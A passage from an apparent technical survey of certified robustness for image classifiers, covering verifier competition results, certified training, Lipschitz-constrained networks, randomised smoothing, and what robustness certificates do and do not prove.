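|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, one network | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Traffic signs, three networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
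| ImageNet, one VGG network | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

These counts are useful for comparing verifiers, but they are not certified accuracies. They are a poor measure of how often the networks are robust because the designers deliberately chose hard problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which PGD found an adversarial example, which explains the zero in the fourth column.

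Results from SobolBox show why soundness matters. The tool samples inputs to look for violations and can report that a claim holds without proving it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 problems about text classifiers, it gave 1,031 answers, and the organisers judged 403 of them wrong when they checked counterexamples with a rounding tolerance of one millionth.

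On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported that 190 of the 200 claims held, far more than α,β-CROWN reported. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at most 171 could be true. NNV still received full marks under the strict scoring rule, because some of the counterexamples narrowly failed when the organisers ran them on different hardware. Under the rule that allowed a small tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers were counted as wrong, and α,β-CROWN had the best score on all 16 regular benchmarks. The tolerant scoring is more believable here, though rounding does create difficulties for proofs about deployed software.

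### What changed in 2026

The seventh competition, in July 2026, was larger, with 24 regular benchmarks and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%.

A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6 points, ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built it in two months by directing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck combines known techniques with a new branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. The organisers' list of tools with wrong answers or missing counterexamples has one entry for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck. This is encouraging evidence that AI can write strong verifiers, although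 agreement with other tools in a competition does not prove that the code is sound.

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems and Vibecheck solved 158. α,β-CROWN had solved 129 the year before on the same networks, but the organisers draw the images at random, so some of the rise could be due to easier images.

One new entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branch-and-bound contributes, because it doesn't use it. It runs PGD to look for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. It solved 1,551 regular problems, nearly half as many as the winner. On CIFAR-100, though, it found 33 counterexamples and proved no claims, while α,β-CROWN also found 33 and proved 127 claims. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the difference.

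In a new benchmark of six networks that certified training had made easier to verify, α,β-CROWN still failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The undecided cases make comparisons between networks unreliable. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the test images undecided. A wider network had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, but 14.33% were undecided. If most of the wider network's undecided images are robust, it could be the better network. The competition used 60 problems from this collection, chosen to include many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

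A verifier may do worse on an unfamiliar network than in the competition, because teams tune their tools for the benchmarks. König and colleagues therefore tested verifiers roughly as a user would find them, on 79 digit and CIFAR-10 networks. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year. No verifier was best on every problem, and strong ones often solved different problems, so it makes sense to run several. Most of the tools supported only ReLU networks.

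### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The 138-million-parameter VGG network makes verification look more scalable than it is. Its inputs have 150,528 values, but the problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. A single pixel has only three colour values, so when only one changes, most of the network's calculations hardly vary and most of its ReLUs are stable. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems in 2025, including at least one in which every value could change. One of the 18 answers was a counterexample, however, so it may not have proved robustness in that case. The benchmark's description also does not give ε, and without it the number of changing pixels is a poor guide to difficulty. The results do not show that a verifier can prove a VGG network robust at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

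The vision transformers better show how hard ordinary perturbation sets are to verify. Transformers compare parts of an image using multiplications and softmax, which are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers cut the networks down to two or three layers and changed one standard component. The resulting networks have about 70,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. All 3,072 input values may change, but by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 problems undecided.

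By comparison, the ImageNet network that Wang, Li and colleagues made robust by adversarial training has a billion parameters, about 14,000 times as many as these transformers and more than 250 times as many as the larger CIFAR-100 network. Parameter count is a crude measure of difficulty, which also depends on the number of unstable ReLUs, the depth and the size of the perturbation set. But the gap is so large that current tools are far from being able to verify such a model exactly on a ball of useful size.

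Better branching can reduce the number of subproblems. A lookahead strategy tries several splits, computes how much each would improve the bounds, and picks the best. The trial calculations can also reveal constraints that help later. Adding lookahead to α,β-CROWN and to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, has made them faster and allowed them to solve up to 57% more problems. But the search can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. If each additional one doubled the work, a verifier twice as fast could handle only one more in the same time.

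Memory also limits verification. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs has about a billion weights, which occupy roughly 4 GB before the verifier stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting this load across two GPUs. Dividing both the weights and the calculations cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB, but forced them to use intervals for some intermediate bounds, which caused the errors of up to 792 in the six-layer network. Dividing only the stored weights, and reassembling each layer when needed, gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU. This method cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network.

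During branch-and-bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable α slopes of the individual ReLUs. Neither method divides these slopes, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin recommend working on them next. More memory would let a verifier load larger networks and process more subproblems at once, but it would not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of splits a proof requires.

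## How are networks made certifiable, and what does it cost?

A network can withstand strong attacks on most images and still be almost impossible to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured this gap on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 2/255. An adversarially trained network classified 88.2% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.3% under AutoAttack. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified only six of the first 500 test images (1.2%). A second network of the same design, trained to be easy to verify, classified 81.6% of ordinary images correctly and 70.7% under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4%.

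For roughly seven images in ten, the attacks found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof of robustness, so it is unknown whether the first, adversarially trained network is robust on those images. The 1.2% therefore does not show that the network is fragile. A developer who needs a guarantee has to design or train the network to be easier to verify, which usually lowers its accuracy. At 8/255, the verifier certified 35.8% of the second network's images and none of the first's, but the second network's accuracy on ordinary images was 55.1%, compared with 78.2% for the first.

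### Training on the bounds

Adversarial training reduces the loss at the worst point an attack can find, whereas certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss. At each step of certified training, the software computes a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each other class's score, then calculates the loss from those bounds instead of the network's actual output.

The toy network used earlier to explain verification shows the difference. Its true class led by a margin m of 2.5 at the centre of the square and 0.5 at the worst point, but interval bounds guaranteed only that m was at least −1.5. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.08 at the centre, 0.47 at the worst point and 1.70 for the interval bound. No attack can produce a loss above 0.47. Certified training adjusts the weights to reduce the bound of 1.70. Once this loss bound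 falls below log 2, about 0.69, the lower bound on m is positive and the prediction is certified.

One way to bring it down is to train the network to compute something simpler. The toy network's formula was m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose training changed this to m = 2.5 − 2ReLU(x₁). The true minimum is still 0.5, and interval arithmetic now finds it exactly, because no two terms depend on the same input in conflicting ways. But the new network ignores x₂, so if x₂ carried useful information about the class, the network is now less accurate as well as easier to verify.

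Tighter bounds, such as CROWN's straight lines, usually train worse networks than interval bounds do, even though interval bounds are the loosest in common use. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds. A tighter method may choose between two lines for each ReLU, and a tiny change in a weight can switch the choice and make the bound jump, which hinders gradient descent. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that another advantage of interval training is that it produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight, whereas training with other bounds does not.

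### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training simplifies a network more than necessary, because a branch-and-bound verifier can later prove many claims that intervals cannot. Recent methods therefore combine the two losses. The simplest, MTL-IBP, uses

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss on interval bounds

With α = 0.1, the toy network's loss would be 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70, or about 0.6. SABR instead uses PGD to find a high-loss point, then computes interval bounds on a small box around it rather than on the whole perturbation set. Neither loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

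The best α can be small. Melis and colleagues tried values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, accuracy on ordinary images rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

De Palma's second network also learned from the first, an approach called distillation. Besides using the mixed loss, training penalised the student network when its internal signals differed from those of its adversarially trained teacher anywhere in the perturbation set. Averaged over six runs at 2/255, distillation raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. Melis and colleagues instead trained the student to match the teacher's class probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, certified 65.1% of test images, with 79.2% ordinary accuracy.

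De Palma's method certified only 59.8% when Melis and colleagues reran it in their own software. They used a different teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap.

Some of the reported progress in certified training may be due to tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran an automatic search over 300 settings for each method on each benchmark. They kept every setting that no other beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy, which gives a curve of trade-offs instead of a single point. The search improved on nearly all published results. CROWN-IBP, a method from before 2020, gained almost six points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Newer methods still had a clear advantage at small limits, but at 8/255 all the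 methods performed about equally well, and certified accuracy has hardly improved since interval training began.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested the effect of a common bad habit, choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every trade-off curve on CIFAR-10 got worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore correct counts of proofs on those test images, but they somewhat overstate the certified accuracy to expect on new ones.

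### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A different approach makes the proof almost free. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

Suppose F gives the class scores, and class y leads class j by a margin m. The attacker wants to lower the score of y and raise the score of j. If the scores may move a total distance of D, the most efficient way is to lower one by D/√2 and raise the other by D/√2, which shrinks the gap by √2 · D. Since D is at most L‖δ‖₂, the gap after the change is at least

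m − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

This stays positive as long as

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L)

With a margin m = 0.4 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.283, or 72/255. Certification requires no search, because one ordinary run of the network gives the margin. For L∞, the radius is m/(2L) by the same reasoning, where L is the largest change in any score per unit of L∞ change to the input.

The hard part is knowing L. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch any vector, and ReLU's is 1 because it never increases distances. But if each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, and the certified radius in the example shrinks to less than 0.0003. The network might be far less sensitive than this product implies, since no single change to the input is likely to be stretched by the maximum in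 every layer.

Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so multiplying the layers' constants does not loosen the bound on the whole network. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep matrices orthogonal or nearly orthogonal during training. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The second computes each matrix from unrestricted numbers, using a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. The third changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

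Training also has to produce large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins has valid certificates that are too small to be useful. Large margins alone are not enough. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

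### LipNeXt and the problem with attention

These networks used to be small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters. Its training method multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation at every step, which takes little computation to approximate when the steps are small. It also replaces convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to compare neighbouring pixels. A filter applied to a single channel preserves lengths exactly only if it has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, and such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its internal signals by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

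On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model certified 41.2% of test images at an L2 radius of 36/255, with 57.0% ordinary accuracy. The previous best for networks of this kind was 40.7%, but that network was trained with extra artificial images and LipNeXt was not. The previous best without such images was 37.6%. A separate LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4% of test images at that radius, with 41.0% ordinary accuracy, compared with a previous best of 14.2% certified.

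Larger models kept improving. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, larger models needed artificial images to avoid overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. This would be useful at first, but each further five points would require doubling the data again.

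LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, their central component. An attention layer multiplies parts of the input together, and there is no fixed limit on how fast such products can change. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit as x grows. Replacing the products with squared distances gives a finite limit, but that limit rises with the number of image parts. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

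### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, and never looks inside it. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If the winning label has probability p under the noise, with p above one half, then g gives the same label for every image within the L2 radius

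R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof has much in common with the argument linking noise errors to adversarial examples.

1. Let S be the set of noisy images that f labels "panda". Noise centred on the original image x lands in S with probability p.
2. An attacker moves x by a distance r, which moves the centre of the noise. The question is how low the probability of landing in S can now be.
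3. Nothing is known about S except p, so assume the worst shape. To keep probability p before the move and have as little as possible afterwards, S should consist of the points that lose the most probability. These are the points farthest back, opposite to the direction of the move.
4. The worst S is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The distance from x to this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) for noise to land in S with probability p.
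5. After the move, the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

For other shapes of S, the probability falls more slowly and the true safe radius is larger. Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantee amounts to a Lipschitz bound, since Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The known constant comes from the noise instead of from the layers.

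### What the samples cost

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the software estimates it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allows a failure probability of 0.1%. If 9,900 copies get the same label, then p is at least about 0.9865, with 99.9% confidence. Using this lower figure reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to about 1.11.

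The guarantee can therefore be wrong, but only through sampling error. The 0.1% limits the chance of a faulty certificate, not the chance that an attack succeeds, so one should expect at most ten faulty certificates over 10,000 images. If the lower bound on p is correct, no attack within the radius can change the ideal vote. But the deployed system also has to estimate that vote from a limited number of samples.

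Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap to just 3.8σ. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Sun and colleagues an average of 14 seconds on a consumer graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples, but even 100 runs per image is a lot of computation for a car processing camera images.

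*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. It also reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 3 (L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. However, a network is only roughly linear, so these figures are guarantees only if the method also accounts for the error of the approximation, which is the first thing to check given such a large improvement.

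### Cleaning up the noise

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the brightness range, and ordinary networks fail on such images. Developers can train the classifier on noisy images or use denoised smoothing, which passes each noisy copy through a denoising network before classifying it. Because the proof treats everything after the noise as a black box, the two networks can be any size and need no special design. Sun and colleagues' ImageNet system uses a diffusion model (the kind used to generate images) with 552 million parameters as the denoiser and a transformer with 305 million as the classifier.

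The main choice is σ. Sun and colleagues report these certified accuracies on ImageNet for this kind of system without further training.

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The zero results from the sampling cap, which is only 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6. Adding more noise raises the cap but obscures more of the image.

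Choosing σ separately for each image might avoid the trade-off, but an attacker could then change an image so that the system picks a different σ. Sun and colleagues address this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. The final radius is the smaller of two certified radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the label, and the two failure probabilities add up. The system took 60% longer per image and beat the best earlier method of this kind at most radii. On ImageNet it certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better up to radius 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1 does better at 2, so the adaptive version is useful mainly when a single system must cover the whole range.

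A denoiser introduces errors that were absent from the classifier's training data, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most difficult of them. For digits, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps add randomness of their own, so using more steps does not reliably help.

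### The best results side by side

The table lists strong results from 2025 and 2026, plus SortNet, an older network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under L∞. "Ordinary" means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
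| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | L∞, 1/255 | De Palma's distillation | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
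| ImageNet | L2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

Rows with different norms are not comparable, even when their radii look alike. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than one brightness step, while the same radius under L∞ lets every value move by 36 steps. On ImageNet, even an L2 change of 1, spread evenly, moves each value by only about two-thirds of a step. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover the usual ImageNet test of 4/255 under L∞, which is far larger than any radius in the table.

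An L2 certificate can sometimes be converted into an L∞ certificate. On CIFAR-10, the corners of the L∞ ball of radius 2/255 lie at an L2 distance of 0.43 from its center, so an L2 certificate of 0.5 covers the whole ball. Denoised smoothing therefore certifies at least 57.0% of images at L∞ radius 2/255, with high probability, compared with 65.1% for a network trained for L∞. An L∞ certificate of 2/255 does not cover the L2 ball of radius 0.5, because an L2 change of that size can alter a single value by 127/255.

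The last two rows use the same norm and radius, and smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. But smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic and takes thousands of network runs, while LipNeXt's is deterministic and takes one run.

### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

Some of the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap. A classifier can't give an image in the overlap both labels, so at most one of the two photographs can be certified for its correct label. More generally, the Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task, and letting an attacker alter the images can raise this error but never lower it. Calculating the increase requires the exact distribution of the data, which is not available for photographs.

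The trade-off can also arise when the classes are easy to tell apart. In one artificial task, the labels are +1 and −1, and one input value equals the label 90% of the time. Another 10,000 values each equal 0.03 times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging these weak values gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every value by 0.03 can erase all the information in them, and one who can shift them by 0.06 can usually give the average the wrong sign. No classifier can be right more than 90% of the time against either attacker, and one that relies on the average is almost always wrong against the stronger attacker. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a task of this kind in 2019. The weak values behave like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

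Neither argument explains most of the loss on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 8/255 to be about 90%, and their adversarially trained network reached 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on ordinary images. The best certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%, with 54.8% on ordinary images. Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data and computation, which accounts for some of the gap between the two networks, but much of it is probably due to making robustness provable.

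In principle, a classifier can be made certifiable without losing accuracy. For any two-class classifier, we can replace the score with the distance from the image to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, without changing any prediction. Moving an image by some distance changes its distance to the boundary by at most the same amount, so the new score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value is the exact safe radius. Brau and colleagues also describe a proof that suitable ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any such score as closely as desired on a bounded region. So, at least with two classes, if an accurate and robust network exists, an accurate network that is easy to certify also exists. The theory gives no practical way to find that network, which might have to be enormous.

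Current methods add limits of their own. The toy network is robust, but straight-line bounds alone could not prove it. Training networks to satisfy such bounds therefore rules out networks like it, however robust they are. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where SortNet does better. At that radius, De Palma's distilled networks averaged 36.4% accuracy under attack and 35.1% certified accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 1.3 points. At 2/255, it could add up to six.

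On MNIST the loss of accuracy is already small. AD-CERT's network for L∞ changes of 0.3 was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than its adversarially trained teacher on ordinary digits, but slightly more accurate under attack.

### Luck in training

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a different network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of 100 test images that α,β-CROWN could certify at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing, because the 11 papers they surveyed reported gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals.

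That conclusion goes too far, because these networks were trained in the ordinary way, while the surveyed papers mostly study methods designed to make networks certifiable. Le and Cao also found the largest spread where average certified accuracy falls most steeply, from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At that rate, two networks whose safe radii differ by 0.001 can differ by about 30 points in certified accuracy.

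Certified training appears to be much more stable. Over six runs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's average certified accuracy had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points, and at 8/255 the interval was ±0.5 points. Many recently claimed gains are no larger than this. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues report 35.84% for AD-CERT and 35.52% for De Palma's method, a difference of 0.32 points that could easily be due to the choice of seed.

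## What does a robustness certificate prove, and what does it not?

A robustness certificate for an image x proves that the network gives the same label to every image in a stated set around x. Writing F(x) for the predicted class, the claim is

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A robustness certificate does not take the true class into account. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the certificate proves only that the network also labels every nearby image "dog". Brau and colleagues describe this as certifying that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require having the right answer when the network makes its prediction, and they know of no method that comes close to certifying it.

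Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same label with probability 0.75. Leaving sampling error aside, randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 would give every possible image a certificate of radius 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, this classifier would be right 10% of the time. Its certified accuracy would also be 10%, because that measure counts only images with both a certificate and the correct label. The share of images with a certificate would be 100%, so that figure is useless on its own.

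### Certificates for attacked images

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the network labels differently. Researchers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but if someone has already altered the image, the nearest one with a different label may be one that the network gets right. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot be used to tell whether an image has been attacked, and that the only reliable warning is a missing certificate.

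For example, suppose a single number stands for the whole image, and a network classifies values below 0.5 as "stop sign" and values above it as "speed limit". An attacker changes the image of a real stop sign from 0.4 to 0.7. The network now classifies it as "speed limit", and a verifier can correctly certify this wrong classification for any radius below 0.2.

How much this matters depends on where the certified images come from. Developers measure certified accuracy on unaltered test images with known labels. If the network labels one of these images correctly and has a certificate for it, every altered version within ε also gets the correct label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but point out that a deployed system receives images without labels or any indication of which ones have been altered.

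*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that deployed systems also have a guarantee, though a weaker one.

1. The system receives an image x′ and obtains a certificate of radius ε for it.
2. Assume that the attacker cannot change an image by more than ε. The original image x then lies within ε of x′.
3. The certificate therefore covers x, so F(x) = F(x′), and the attack has not changed the label.

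In the stop sign example, an attacker limited to ε = 0.15 could move the sign from 0.4 to 0.55 at most. The boundary would be only 0.05 away, so the wrong answer could not have a certificate of radius 0.15. More generally, if the original label holds everywhere within a distance r₁ of the original image, and a different label holds everywhere within r₂ of the attacked image, the two regions cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least r₁ + r₂.

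The proof depends on step 2, an assumption that nobody can check by looking at the received image. A person who uploads a file can change it as much as they like. Even if the assumption holds, the label is only the one the network would have given the original image, and that label may have been wrong. Cullen and colleagues' objection is strong against an operator who treats a certificate on an incoming image as a sign that the label is right, but it has little force against certified accuracy measured on labelled test images.

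### Wrong labels with strong certificates

The limit ε is supposed to stand in for what people would fail to notice, so it matters whether an attacker can exceed it and still produce a natural-looking image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack to do this. Their Shadow Attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change δ. Instead, it looks for the δ that minimises

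L(x + δ, wrong label) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂T(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

The first term is the loss for a chosen wrong label. C penalises large average changes to a colour channel, T penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. The weights λ₁ to λ₃ set the strength of each penalty. The resulting change resembles soft shading, which can have a large norm without looking strange.

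Ghiasi and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier by averaging the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image. The aim was to make the wrong label win on as many copies as possible, which produces a large certified radius. They tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and ten target classes on ImageNet, and kept the best result. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier gave an answer. A stricter version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table gives the average certified L2 radii.

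| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certificates than the natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues say this of their results in general, but on ImageNet the attacked images had larger certificates only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. The CIFAR-10 results show that an attacker can defeat a detector that flags images with small certified radii. Cullen and colleagues call this kind of detection a heuristic with no theory behind it, although many adversarial examples do lie close to a decision boundary.

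The changes need not be huge. A natural image with a radius of 0.47 and an attacked version with a radius of 0.65 must be at least 1.12 apart. That distance, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is about five brightness steps per value, although the actual changes may have been larger.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which issue L∞ certificates. At a radius of 2/255, an average of 46% of attacks on small networks and 50% of attacks on large ones produced a wrong label with a certificate. (The paper's text gives 15%, which conflicts with its table.) The small networks gave a correct label with a certificate to 42% of natural images, and the large ones to 46%. At 8/255, about 33% of attacks produced a wrong label with a certificate, while 28% to 29% of natural images received a correct label with a certificate.

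All of these certificates remain technically correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues themselves say. The attacked images lie outside the certified balls around the originals.

Certificates can also help an attacker find adversarial examples. A certificate of radius r shows that the model gives every image within r the same label, so the attacker can skip that region. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues describe an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would hinder black-box attackers, but a white-box attacker can compute the certificates anyway. This seems a smaller problem than certified wrong labels, since the adversarial examples that certificates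 help to find still lie outside the certified region.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

A certificate can also cover too large a region. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5 under L∞. An attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey one, so a network can have certificates for all images only if it gives them all the same label.

Real benchmarks have come close to this. Researchers often test MNIST networks against pixel changes of 0.3 or 0.4, which can turn a black background and white ink into two similar greys. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether such changes alter what people see. For each of 100 digits, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to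 resemble it as much as ε permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change (L∞) | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
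| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

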